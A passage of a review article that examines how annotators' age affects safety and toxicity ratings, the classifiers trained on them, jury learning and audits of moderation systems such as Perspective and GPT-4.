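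Language may partly explain the Sinosphere raters' low agreement with other people. The comments were in English, and raters only had to describe themselves as fluent. Sinosphere raters said they did not understand 2% of the comments, compared with 6% in North America, though they seem unlikely to have understood more. But poor comprehension should also reduce agreement within the group, and it did not obviously do so among the over-50s.

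None of these figures shows which age group took more offence. Maurer and colleagues modelled how high D3CODE's ratings were and found an age effect only in an interaction for annotators from Egypt.

### Younger raters called more conversations unsafe

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) combined DICES-350 with a companion set of 990 conversations rated by people in the US and India, for 252 raters and 1,340 conversations in all. Their model predicts whether a rating is safe, unsure or unsafe from the rater's ethnicity, gender, age and education. It includes a random intercept for each rater and a separate baseline for each conversation.

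The share of "unsafe" ratings fell with age. The estimate for age is 0.65 in the main model and 0.67 in a simpler one, where values below 1 mean fewer "unsafe" ratings. The estimate for conversation severity is above 1, as expected if higher values mean more "unsafe" ratings. One sentence in the paper mistakenly states that older cohorts gave fewer "safe" ratings, which contradicts its tables.

The paper presents these figures as odds ratios, but they come from a probit model, which does not produce true odds ratios. By a rough conversion, if 30% of Gen Z's ratings were "unsafe", the simpler model would predict about 19% for otherwise similar people of Gen X or older. This gap is in the same direction as the one Kumar and colleagues found for toxicity, but much larger.

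The effect of age also seems to vary by ethnicity. In the conversations that experts graded for severity, the estimate for age was 0.55 among white raters but about 0.91, close to no effect, among East Asian raters. The difference was less certain when all the conversations were included. Only 24 raters were East Asian, or about eight per generation if their ages were evenly spread, so a few individuals could account for much of the difference. The estimates for Black raters also suggest a weaker age effect than among white raters, but they are too imprecise to distinguish the two groups.

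There is reason to doubt how strong the overall effect is. Raters' personal baselines have a standard deviation of about 0.9 on the model's scale. With 64 raters from Gen Z and 117 from Gen X or older, the difference between the groups should have a standard error of at least 0.14, but the published interval implies about half that. One possible cause is that some people who took part in several rounds had different ages on record, since the age groups add up to 254 people but there were only 252 raters. A change in these people's ratings between rounds could then appear as an effect of age. Correcting the standard error alone would still leave the effect about four standard errors from zero.

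A bigger problem is that it is unclear who belongs to the oldest group. Homan and colleagues list 117 people of Gen X or older. Aroyo and colleagues, describing the same two sets of conversations, list only 74, even counting people whose ratings they later removed. They give no age for 56 of the 173 people who rated the larger set. If Homan and colleagues counted people of unknown age as Gen X or older, the age effect would partly be a difference between people who stated their age and people who did not. A misprint in either table could also explain the mismatch. Until someone repeats the analysis with checked ages, the direction of the age effect is more believable than its size.

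One of the paper's examples shows how little a single item reveals. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 67% of those in Gen X or older and 55% of Gen Z. This reverses the overall pattern, but with so few people in each group, a gap of 12 points could easily be chance. The gap between Black raters (70%) and white raters (36%) is nearly three times as wide.

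### How both results can be true

Homan and colleagues found a strong age effect and Prabhakaran and colleagues found no age pattern in partly overlapping data, mainly because they measured different things. For example, if every conversation is exactly ten percentage points more likely to be called unsafe by a younger rater than by an older one, younger raters might call 40% of conversations unsafe and older raters 30%. The two groups would still agree completely about which conversations are worse, and would differ only in how readily they call a conversation unsafe.

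Krippendorff's alpha and its cross-group version both adjust for how often people use each label, which removes most of the effect of a difference in strictness. In this example, GAI would be 1.10 for the older group and 0.96 for the younger one, regardless of how well people agree in general. Those values are close to the range in DICES-350, where no GAI value was significant, so GRASP could easily miss a gap large enough to change many labels.

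The two analyses also used different people. Prabhakaran and colleagues looked only at the 104 US raters of DICES-350, while more than half of the raters in Homan and colleagues' larger analysis came from the companion set. Homan and colleagues did not include country in their model, although ethnicity partly stands in for it. If the Indian raters were older or younger than the American ones, some of the apparent age effect could be due to differences between countries.

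A platform would care about the two measures for different reasons. It can approximate either age group's judgement by moving its threshold if the groups differ only in strictness, but no single threshold will suit both if they disagree about which items are worse.

### Sexist tweets

EXIST is well suited to measuring differences in strictness between age groups, but the published analysis gives no figure for age and does not say which age band was strictest. In *Analysis of Annotator Demographics in Sexism Detection*, Tahaei and Bergler (2024) compared how often different groups labelled tweets as sexist. For most traits, they found a difference of about 10% between the lowest and highest groups. Multiracial annotators chose "sexist" 54% of the time and Black annotators 41%. Annotators from Italy did so 51% of the time and those from Poland 39%.

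Some of the reported differences may come from the tweets rather than the annotators. Spanish-speaking annotators chose "sexist" 49% of the time, compared with 41% for English speakers, but if each group rated tweets in its own language, the Spanish tweets may have been more sexist. An age comparison would avoid this problem if people from all three age bands rated every tweet.

The comparison would also be fairly precise. With about 240 people in each band, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about four points if individuals' rates of choosing "sexist" have a standard deviation of 15 points. Anyone with the disaggregated data could run it in an afternoon.

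Comparisons of EXIST labels by age would need careful interpretation because the "sexist" label covers tweets that describe or condemn sexism as well as tweets that express it. One tweet reports that a young pupil could not believe he had lost a race to a girl. An annotator who labels it "not sexist" may tolerate sexism, or may just think that the person reporting the remark did nothing wrong. If younger and older annotators read the instructions differently, their labels could differ even if they found the same remarks offensive.

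### Generated images

DIVE is the clearest example of a near-zero age difference. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating for how harmful raters personally found the images was 0.97 for Gen Z, 0.96 for millennials and 0.96 for people aged 44 or over. By contrast, women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85, while Black raters averaged 1.20 and white raters 0.77. The three generations also gave nearly identical estimates of how harmful others would find the images, averaging 1.28, 1.30 and 1.27.

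Rastogi and colleagues also calculated the probability that a random rating from one group was higher than a random rating from another, where 0.5 means no difference and ties presumably count as half. For harm to oneself, the probability was 0.503 for Gen Z over the oldest group, compared with 0.55 for women over men and 0.57 for Black raters over white raters. They report the age difference as statistically significant, which is surprising because with about 10,700 ratings per generation, a simple version of the test would have a standard error of about 0.004, larger than the 0.003 difference. Their test adjusted for other traits and for the topic of the image, which may explain the result, but the difference is too small to matter in practice.

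Age made more difference to cohesion, at least in combination with ethnicity. The table gives each group's GAI. One asterisk marks p < 0.05, and two mark results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Ethnicity | 18–27 | 28–43 | 44+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.04 | 1.05* | 0.97 |
| Black | 1.39** | 1.30** | 1.06 |
| White | 1.19* | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Latinx | 1.12* | 1.08 | 0.83 |
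| South Asian | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| East Asian | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

Young Black raters agreed with one another noticeably more than with everyone else, while Black raters aged 44 or over did so only slightly. A pool balanced by age alone would miss this pattern. In every ethnic group, the youngest raters were more cohesive than the oldest, but this could be because the age bands differ in width. The youngest band spans ten years, while the oldest could span forty or more and so mixes people who grew up in very different times. No combination of age and gender had a significant GAI.

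The averages could also hide differences over particular kinds of image. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, drawn either from one group or from everyone else, and looked for images that one panel would usually call unsafe and the other safe. Gen Z panels flagged more images with biased content, such as stereotypes, than panels from older generations. Age made little difference for violent and sexually explicit images. This fits the idea that younger people are more sensitive to attacks on identity, though the New Zealand survey of offensive words mostly did not support that idea. The differences were larger for ethnicity. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 biased images, out of 450, that panels of other raters passed as safe.

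## Classifiers trained on labels from different age groups

The age gap in a classifier's decisions can be larger or smaller than the gap in the ratings. Most datasets keep one label per comment, usually the majority vote, which widens the gap on borderline comments. Al Kuwatly and colleagues trained separate classifiers on labels from younger and older annotators and found significant differences, though different norms are probably only part of the reason. Other researchers have given a single model each annotator's age, but this has added little once the model could learn from that person's own ratings.

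### How voting changes an age gap

Suppose that a younger rater would flag a particular comment with probability 0.6 and an older rater with probability 0.4. If five raters vote, and each flags the comment with probability p, the chance that a majority flags it is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five votes to flag. A majority flags the comment 68% of the time in a young pool and 32% of the time in an old one, so a gap of 20 points between raters becomes a gap of about 36 points between labels. In a pool that is 80% young, a random rater flags the comment with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and a majority flags it 61% of the time, which is much closer to the young pool's rate than to the old pool's.

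Larger panels make each label steadier, but they further widen the gap between labels from the young and old pools. With eleven raters, the figures are 75% for the young pool and 25% for the old pool.

Majority voting narrows the gap between age groups on clear comments. If 90% of younger raters and 70% of older ones would flag a comment, majorities of five would flag it 99% and 84% of the time, so the gap falls from 20 points to 15. When the gap is small, a vote of five widens it if between about 24% and 76% of people would flag the comment, and narrows it otherwise. At 50%, the vote nearly doubles the gap.

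The calculation assumes that the five raters are drawn at random from the pool and vote independently, though they can differ in strictness. The 0.6 and 0.4 must be the flagging rates for a single comment. If younger raters instead flagged 60% of all comments and always agreed on which ones, voting would not change the labels.

The classifier's threshold can widen the gap again. A classifier that learned accurately from many comments like this one would score them 0.68 if trained on the young pool's majority labels and 0.32 if trained on the old pool's. A website that treats scores above 0.5 as toxic would act on all of these comments in the first case and none in the second. Training on the share of annotators who flagged each comment avoids the majority vote, but the resulting scores of 0.6 and 0.4 still fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

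### Classifiers trained on annotators under and over 30

Al Kuwatly and colleagues selected 8,478 comments from Wikipedia Detox, about 7% of the dataset, that at least six annotators under 30 and six over 30 had judged. They gave each comment three labels for whether it contained a personal attack: one from six random younger annotators, one from six random older annotators, and one from three of each. Every classifier trained on the same 6,782 comments, with 1,696 left for testing, so only the labels differed.

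The researchers trained the classifier, a small language model called DistilBERT that was pretrained on general text, for two passes through the comments. They trained 20 classifiers for each kind of label, drawing a new sample of annotators each time. The table gives the average F1 scores.

| Labels used for testing | Trained on under-30 labels | Trained on over-30 labels | Trained on mixed labels |
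|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.860 |
| Over 30 | 0.833 | 0.870 | 0.860 |
| Mixed | 0.863 | 0.883 | 0.879 |

The over-30 classifiers scored higher than the under-30 classifiers on every set of labels, including those from under-30 annotators. The under-30 classifiers did worst on over-30 labels, where they scored 0.833, compared with 0.870 for the over-30 classifiers.

Al Kuwatly and colleagues took a significant difference in performance as evidence that the groups hold different norms. They concluded that age plays a notable role in how people perceive attacks, and that training on pooled labels does not seem fair to every group, even when the pool is balanced. Their figures for age don't support the second conclusion very well. The mixed classifiers scored 0.860 on both groups' labels, the most even result in the table. They scored only one point lower on over-30 labels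 than classifiers trained on that group's labels, and no lower on under-30 labels than classifiers trained on those.

### Different norms, noisy labels or more attacks

Training on a group's own labels gives the best predictions of those labels for the over-30 group but not for the under-30 group. If the groups differed only in their norms, it should do so for both. The F1 scores therefore seem to reflect both an advantage from matching training and test labels and a general advantage from training on one of the groups.

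The study's scores for all four traits make it possible to roughly separate these effects. In the table below, the matching advantage is the classifiers' average F1 on their own group's labels minus their average F1 on the other group's labels. The training advantage is the difference in F1 between the two groups' classifiers, averaged over both groups' test labels. Both are in points of 0.01 F1.

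| Trait | Matching advantage | Training advantage | Group whose labels trained better classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.6 | 2.1 | Over 30 |
| Gender | 0.4 | 0.0 | Neither |
| First language | 0.7 | 3.9 | Native English speakers |
| Education | 0.8 | 3.9 | High school or below |

Age has the largest matching advantage of the four, so the table gives some support to the idea that younger and older annotators systematically disagree about what counts as an attack. But the training advantage is slightly larger, and different norms alone would not produce it.

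The evidence counts against label noise as the explanation for the difference between the two age groups' classifiers. Annotators over 30 did agree with one another slightly more than those under 30 (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 against 0.47), and more consistent labels should train classifiers that do better on everyone's labels. But men also agreed more than women (0.51 against 0.45), and the two groups' labels trained equally good classifiers. Native English speakers agreed less than non-native speakers (0.46 against 0.50), yet their labels trained much better classifiers. Noise also fails to explain why the under-30 classifiers scored lower on the more consistent over-30 labels than on their own group's.

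Class balance, the share of comments labelled as attacks, is a better candidate. Suppose that under-30s label 150 of 1,000 comments as attacks, and over-30s label the same 150 plus 30 milder ones. Attacks are rare, so a briefly trained classifier may flag too few comments. If each classifier flags only the clearest 80% of the comments its annotators labelled as attacks, the under-30 classifier flags 120 and the over-30 classifier flags 144. Measured against the under-30s' labels, the under-30 classifier has an F1 score of 0.89 and the over-30 classifier 0.98. The over-30 classifier scores higher because its annotators' stricter labels offset its tendency to flag too few comments.

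In this example, both classifiers find a smaller share of the attacks labelled by over-30s than of those labelled by under-30s. Al Kuwatly and colleagues found the same pattern in all of their classifiers and suggested that the over-30 labels contained harder examples. Mild attacks would be hard examples, so the two explanations are compatible. Unlike in the example, the real over-30 classifiers scored slightly higher on over-30 labels than on under-30 labels. The obvious test would be to count how many comments each group called attacks, but the study's results compare only agreement and classifier performance.

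Class balance also affects F1 directly. A classifier that finds 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of other comments has an F1 of 0.81 if attacks make up 10% of the test set, and 0.84 if they make up 15%. Comparing scores on different test labels is therefore risky. For example, the mixed labels should fall between the two groups' labels, but every classifier scored higher on them than on either group's labels in the age comparison, and lower in the gender comparison.

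The results best fit a fairly simple difference in norms, with annotators over 30 being somewhat stricter about personal attacks on Wikipedia. This matches the small gap that Madhyastha and colleagues found when workers judged Reddit comments without context, but not the survey by Kumar and colleagues, in which people under 35 flagged slightly more.

### What a test over repeated training runs measures

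Al Kuwatly and colleagues used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the F1 scores of the 20 under-30 classifiers and the 20 over-30 classifiers on the mixed labels. The test measures the largest gap between the two groups in the share of classifiers scoring below any given level. The p-value was 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a gap of 90 percentage points. For example, 19 of the under-30 classifiers but only one of the over-30 classifiers might have scored below a particular level.

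This is strong evidence that retraining on the same comments, with annotators from the same pool, would give a similar result, but much weaker evidence that the result would hold for other comments or annotator pools. The researchers also chose the number of classifiers, and with 200 in each group, even a trivial gap could have produced a tiny p-value.

Drawing new annotators for each classifier probably makes the test only slightly more informative. A comment needed only six judgements from each age group, and where a group had exactly six, every draw returned the same people. All 20 classifiers were also tested on the same 1,696 comments. If about 250 of these were attacks, one classifier's F1 would typically change by one or two points with a different random set of comments. The gap between two classifiers would change less, since both are tested on the same comments, but the half-point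 lead of the over-30 classifiers on under-30 labels could easily disappear.

A second experiment shows why a significant difference in classifier performance can't by itself establish that age groups have different norms. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) trained classifiers on fairness judgements from different groups, including people under 38 and people over 38. The classifiers had no clear tendency to do best on the labels of the group they were trained on, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for age was still significant (p < 0.001). The classifiers reproduced the judgements of people over 38 better than those of younger people, possibly regardless of the training data. The paper suggests that dataset size and disagreement within groups contributed.

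### Giving a model the annotator's age

Researchers can train a single model to predict how each annotator would rate a comment, with the annotator's age as an input, instead of training one classifier per age group. If age affects ratings, including it should improve the predictions, though less for a model already trained on that annotator's ratings.

In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues added a layer for each age band to a model that already had a layer for each annotator. The age layers did not significantly improve performance for any band. Each annotator's layer was trained on about 17 ratings on average. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

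| Annotators' age | Number of annotators | Individual layers only | With age layer | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 489 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| 25–34 | 1,861 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| 35–44 | 1,115 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 65.2 |
| 45–54 | 529 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 66.0 |
| 55–64 | 321 | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.8 |
| 65+ | 119 | 63.3 | 64.7 | 62.8 |

The shuffled groups control for the capacity that an extra layer adds to the model, which can raise scores even if the groups are meaningless. In the four youngest bands, the shuffled groups did slightly better than the real ones. The real age layer seems to raise scores much only for people aged 65 or over, but there were just 119 of them and the scores for this group varied by about two points between runs.

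F1 is also insensitive to small age effects. Suppose 34.5% of younger people and 30% of older people would flag a comment. The best guess for anyone of either age is that they won't flag it, so knowing their age doesn't change the prediction or F1. Deciding labels by a vote among annotators can still widen the gap between age groups, so the lack of a gain in F1 does not show that an annotator pool's age mix is harmless.

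Two years later, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether a larger model could learn more from demographics. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3 8B on five rating tasks, including POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and DICES-350's safety ratings. The model received the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, the text with an annotator ID number, or all of these. They trained each version 30 times.

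When the training data included other ratings by the same annotators, adding the four traits improved the model's predictions slightly in every task. Adding the identifying number improved them much more, and using both brought no further gain. When the training data included no ratings by the test annotators, the traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone. If the model had learned how people of a certain age or gender rate, the traits should have improved its predictions for new annotators too.

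The difference seems to arise because a combination of traits can identify a person. POPQUORN's offensiveness raters included 17 white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one Asian man in his fifties with a graduate degree, so those traits are enough to identify him. The researchers found that the gain from demographics came mainly from people with unique profiles, while people with common profiles gained little.

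The null result for new annotators is limited evidence about age because the offensiveness model learned from only 183 annotators. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 points between age groups in POPQUORN would take over a thousand. With 183, a direct statistical comparison would probably miss the difference, and a model could hardly learn it. However, the sentiment task had 1,036 training annotators and showed no meaningful gain either. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Fleisig, Abebe and Klein's *When the Majority Is Wrong* (2023), in which adding demographics to the text improved predictions of individual ratings, while adding annotator ID numbers made them worse.

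### Studies that report large gains

According to *Who and What?*, some studies found that demographics help models, while others found no convincing evidence that they do. Two of the studies that found a benefit copied each comment once per annotator, which probably explains much of their improvement.

*Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) predicted how much annotators would disagree about a text, rather than the label they would give it. One of its datasets was the Social Bias Inference Corpus, in which three people judged whether each social media post could offend anyone. A model that used only the text had an F1 of 66.0. Adding one annotator's age, politics, race and gender raised it to 85.6, which looks like strong evidence that demographics matter.

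To add one annotator at a time, though, Wan and colleagues had to include each post three times, once for each person who rated it. They also tried listing all three annotators' traits in a single entry, which gave the model more demographic information about the panel, but F1 was only 65.4, slightly below the text-only score. The improvement therefore seems to come from repeating the posts, and they acknowledge that repetition may have helped. If copies of a post ended up in both the training and test data, the model could also have memorized its disagreement score, which is the same for every copy.

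Their second dataset, Social Chemistry 101, contains judgements about social norms. On this dataset, adding one annotator's traits lowered F1 from 52.3 to 50.7 at best, although the average squared error fell from 0.056 to 0.009. Repetition could explain the drop in error too.

In a separate test without the text, Wan and colleagues found that age was the most important trait for predicting disagreement. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Social Bias Inference Corpus records age in years and the random forest they used tends to favour traits with many possible values. An exact age also comes closer than gender does to identifying a person. On Social Chemistry 101, adding only age to the text gave an F1 of 49.4, compared with 47.0 for adding only gender, race or education, but all of these were below the text-only score.

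The EXIST sexism dataset is an even clearer case because its design balances age and gender on every tweet. In 2024, Tahaei and Bergler reported an F1 of 0.78 for a model without demographics, 0.81 with age and gender, and 0.83 with education and ethnicity added. The models with demographics trained on six copies of each tweet, one for each annotator, all with the tweet's majority label as the correct answer. If every tweet has one man and one woman from each age band, age and gender cannot help predict which tweets have a sexist majority label. The rise from 0.78 to 0.81 must then come from something else, such as the extra copies or the cleaner text those models received. The inputs also described annotators aged 18–22 as "GenX", a generation several decades older.

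Tahaei and Bergler (2025), in *Demographic Features for Annotation-Aware Classification*, trained a network to predict all six annotators' labels for a tweet, using each annotator's gender, age band and ethnicity. The majority vote of its predictions had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for a standard classifier trained on majority labels. The gain was largest for tweets on which two of the six annotators disagreed with the rest, from 0.58 to 0.65.

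The standard classifier, however, learned from neither individual labels nor demographics. Tahaei and Bergler also trained a model that predicted six separate labels without demographics. It scored 0.75 on individual labels, compared with 0.74 to 0.75 for the model with demographics. They accept that the improvement may therefore come from learning from six labels instead of one. If so, a platform could get the improvement by keeping its annotators' separate labels, without asking their ages.

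The best counterexample is *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), which describes a model made up of smaller networks that can specialise in different demographic groups. On the toxicity ratings, this model outperformed all its competitors for every demographic group. Its advantage was smaller or absent on datasets where demographics had little influence on the ratings. This suggests that the right architecture may find patterns that earlier ones missed. But the competing models differ in more than their use of demographics, so a version with shuffled traits would be a better test of whether the traits caused the gain.

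*Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) found a more modest benefit from using annotators' demographics. They were "somewhat helpful", but models could predict ratings well without them. The paper's best models combined demographics with survey answers and each annotator's past ratings.

### Choosing the raters with jury learning

Predicting individual ratings also lets a platform choose whose judgements to combine. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system in which a moderator specifies a jury, usually of twelve people, by traits such as race, gender, politics or age. The system fills the seats with real annotators from the dataset who have those traits and predicts how each would rate a new comment, without showing it to them.

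The model predicts how a particular annotator would rate a comment, much as a film recommendation service predicts how a user would rate a film. It combines a numerical summary of the comment with similar summaries of the annotator and of the groups they belong to. It was trained on the ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues, which run from 0 for "not at all toxic" to 4. The system averages the twelve jurors' predicted ratings, repeats this for 100 randomly filled juries with the same specification, and takes the median so that an unusual choice of jurors does not decide the result.

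An invented example shows how age could matter. Suppose the model predicts average ratings of 1.15 for people under 35, 0.96 for those aged 35–54 and 0.90 for those over 55, and the platform treats an average of 1 or more as toxic. The table compares juries of twelve.

| Jury | Under 35 | 35–54 | 55+ | Average rating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the pool of Kumar and colleagues | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1.05 | Toxic |
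| Matched to US adults | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.98 | Not toxic |
| Equal seats | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | Toxic, just |

The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. Here, replacing one of the five older jurors with someone under 35 would reverse it. If the decision stays the same under every plausible mix of ages, the age of the pool doesn't matter for that comment.

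Gordon and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions were from people's ratings. A standard classifier that used only the text was off by 0.90 points on average. Adding age and the other recorded group traits reduced the error by about a tenth, to 0.81, and adding the individual annotator reduced the remaining error by about a quarter, to 0.61. This is consistent with the studies by Orlikowski and colleagues, because Gordon and colleagues did not test whether group traits still help a model that already uses the annotator's identity.

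On 550 comments with ten raters each, the model also predicted the panel's average more accurately than the standard classifier, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41. However, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* found that its version of jury learning performed much worse than the leading models on toxicity ratings.

To see which juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit, and could analyse the juries of 16. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46% of the time on the comments whose classification changed, against 37% on the others. Some of the changes probably came from using a different model rather than from the choice of jurors. Comparing the chosen juries with one that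 had the same makeup as the original pool would show how many, but the study compared them only with the standard classifier.

The moderators could set their jurors' race, gender and politics but not age, so the 13.6% figure does not estimate the effect of rebalancing a pool by age. Age alone would probably have a smaller effect, because the age difference in these ratings is modest. In Kumar and colleagues' regression on these ratings, people under 35 were slightly more likely to flag comments, whereas Gordon and colleagues imagine a news site owner who finds that older jurors consider more comments toxic than people aged 18–35 do. Someone who added older jurors to make a filter stricter could therefore end up with a more lenient one.

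Jury learning can give older annotators more seats, but it can only draw on those already in the dataset. Only about 3% of the annotators were 65 or over, and the system rejects a jury if too few people match a seat's description. Gordon and colleagues checked its accuracy by race, gender and politics, and found it much more even across racial groups than the standard classifier's. They did not report its accuracy by age, which a platform would need to know before relying on a jury of older people.

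## Audits of existing moderation models and of language models used as annotators

Most platforms use a moderation model that somebody else trained, so they had no control over who labelled its data, but they can still audit it. An auditor asks people of known age to rate a set of comments, runs the model on the same comments and checks which age group's ratings the model matches best. This requires no access to the training data, so it also works on commercial products. However, the published audits include very few people over 60, and none shows convincingly that a model matches one age group's ratings better than another's.

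### How to tell whom a model matches

In the invented example below, the model's score for each comment equals the share of people under 35 who object to it. The share of people over 55 who object is 20 percentage points lower for every comment.

| Comment | Model's score | Under-35s who object | Over-55s who object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 90% | 70% |
| B | 0.65 | 65% | 45% |
| C | 0.60 | 60% | 40% |
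| D | 0.30 | 30% | 10% |

The model's scores correlate perfectly with both groups' ratings, so an audit based on correlation would find no age bias. One that compared averages would find the model exactly right for under-35s and 20 points too high for over-55s. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags A, B and C. Its decisions then match those of most under-35s on all four comments, but those of most over-55s on only two. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reverses this. Auditors have used all three measures, so their results are hard to compare.

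Older people are scarce in most annotator pools, so a model can also look biased towards the young just because the older group's average ratings are noisier. If seven younger people and one older person rate each comment, the older group's "average" is one person's opinion, and almost any model will match it less closely than it matches the average of the seven.

### Perspective with a threshold for each age group

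Kumar and colleagues used their 2021 survey to audit Perspective, the toxicity classifier that had helped them choose the comments. They had asked each participant about their own desire to see each comment, and they tested how well Perspective's score predicted the answer. They tried every threshold between 0 and 1 and kept the one with the highest F1, first for all participants together, then for each demographic group, and then for each person.

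| Thresholds | Best accuracy | Change from one shared threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 0.37 | – |
| By age | 0.44 | +20.6% |
| By importance of religion | 0.41 | +10.8% |
| By gender | 0.40 | +7.5% |
| By parenthood | 0.39 | +5.4% |
| By politics | 0.37 | 0% |
| By LGBTQ+ status | 0.37 | 0% |
| By race | 0.36 | −2.7% |
| One for each person | 0.68 on average | +86% |

Age-specific thresholds brought the largest gain of any demographic trait, 20.6% in relative terms and seven percentage points in absolute terms. For each trait, however, the paper's table reports the best result in any one group, not the average across groups, and does not identify that group. The survey had six age bands but two categories each for parenthood and race, so there were more chances for a high maximum among the age groups.

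An accuracy of 0.37 is worse than tossing a coin, probably because F1 counts the unwanted comments a filter catches but ignores the comments it correctly leaves alone. If a threshold flags every comment, precision and accuracy both equal the share of comments that people did not want to see. The shared threshold had a precision of 0.35 and an accuracy of 0.37, so it apparently flagged nearly everything. A filter that hid nothing would have been right about 65% of the time.

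This also suggests a simple explanation for the gain from age. The best precision and accuracy for any age group were both 0.44, which a filter that flagged everything would achieve for a group that wanted 44% of comments hidden. Perspective may therefore have predicted that group's wishes no better than any other group's. The group could be one of the two under 35, who called more comments toxic, but the gap between 44% and about 35% would be wider than the gap in their toxicity ratings.

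The survey included many borderline comments, which also lowered the accuracy. In a separate comparison with the median toxicity rating, Perspective's classifications were correct for 98% of the comments it scored below 0.1 but only 37% of those it scored between 0.8 and 0.9. Ordinary traffic contains a much larger share of harmless comments, so accuracy on a platform would be higher, and adjusting the threshold by age would probably help less.

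The 86% gain from individual thresholds is probably an overestimate. The researchers seem to have chosen and scored each person's threshold on the same 20 or so ratings. Anyone who wanted nothing hidden got a threshold of 1, which automatically makes almost every prediction for them correct. Still, ratings vary widely among people of the same age, so individual thresholds would probably beat age-based ones in a fairer test too.

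Perspective's worst mistakes do not obviously favour an age group. Kumar and colleagues examined 100 comments that it scored much higher than people did, and 82% of them contained profanity that participants did not find toxic. One was "holy shit, you are perfect!", which scored 0.83. Among 100 comments that it scored much too low, 39% were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. The survey's oldest participants did not fit the stereotype of an older rater who, like Perspective, overreacts to swearing and misses identity attacks.

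### After Perspective

This audit is now mainly of historical interest because Perspective will run only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February. It cites lower demand for a standalone tool, names no replacement, and offers no help with migration.

Perspective handled up to 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the model. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by about half. An age audit from 2021 may therefore not describe the Perspective of 2026,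 and nobody can rerun the old version to check.

Jigsaw never documented its annotators' demographics, so auditors could not have traced even a clear age gap to the rater pool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Where those datasets record raters' ages, researchers can still compare the scores with each age group's ratings after the service closes.

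The alternatives to Perspective vary in how much they depend on old labels. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so any age skew in those labels probably carries over. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories, but it can change the underlying model without changing the service's name. The same problem made Perspective's results hard to reproduce. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take a written policy as input along with each comment. The policy's writer decides what to forbid, so annotators' ages matter less directly. But if a policy forbids "demeaning" remarks, the model's training still determines which remarks it classifies as demeaning.

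### Five hate speech systems and 484 volunteers

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared several systems with ratings from people of different ages. The volunteers came from LabintheWild, a website where people take tests to learn about themselves. For the hate speech test, 484 people gave 5,005 ratings to 300 statements from DynaHate, a dataset whose creators deliberately wrote hard-to-detect examples. The dataset labels half of these statements as hateful. Volunteers answered "hate speech", "not sure" or "not hate speech".

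The researchers averaged each age band's ratings of each statement, then correlated the averages with DynaHate's labels and with the outputs of four models: Perspective, a commercial classifier called Rewire, an academic one called HateRoBERTa, and OpenAI's GPT-4. The last column below shows an approximate 95% range for GPT-4, calculated using the number of statements implied by the published p-values.

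| Age | Ratings | DynaHate labels | Perspective | Rewire | HateRoBERTa | GPT-4 | Range for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 1,615 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.26 to 0.46 |
| 20–30 | 2,114 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.51 |
| 30–40 | 419 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.42 |
| 40–50 | 256 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.22 to 0.50 |
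| 50–60 | 199 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.41 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models match younger people best, along with Western, White and college-educated people. The correlations are highest for people in their twenties in four of the five columns, but they are nearly as high for people in their forties and mostly lowest for people in their thirties. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a simple bias toward younger people. The ranges for GPT-4 all overlap, and they should be wider because volunteers gave about ten ratings each, so the 199 ratings from people in their fifties probably came from only about 20 people.

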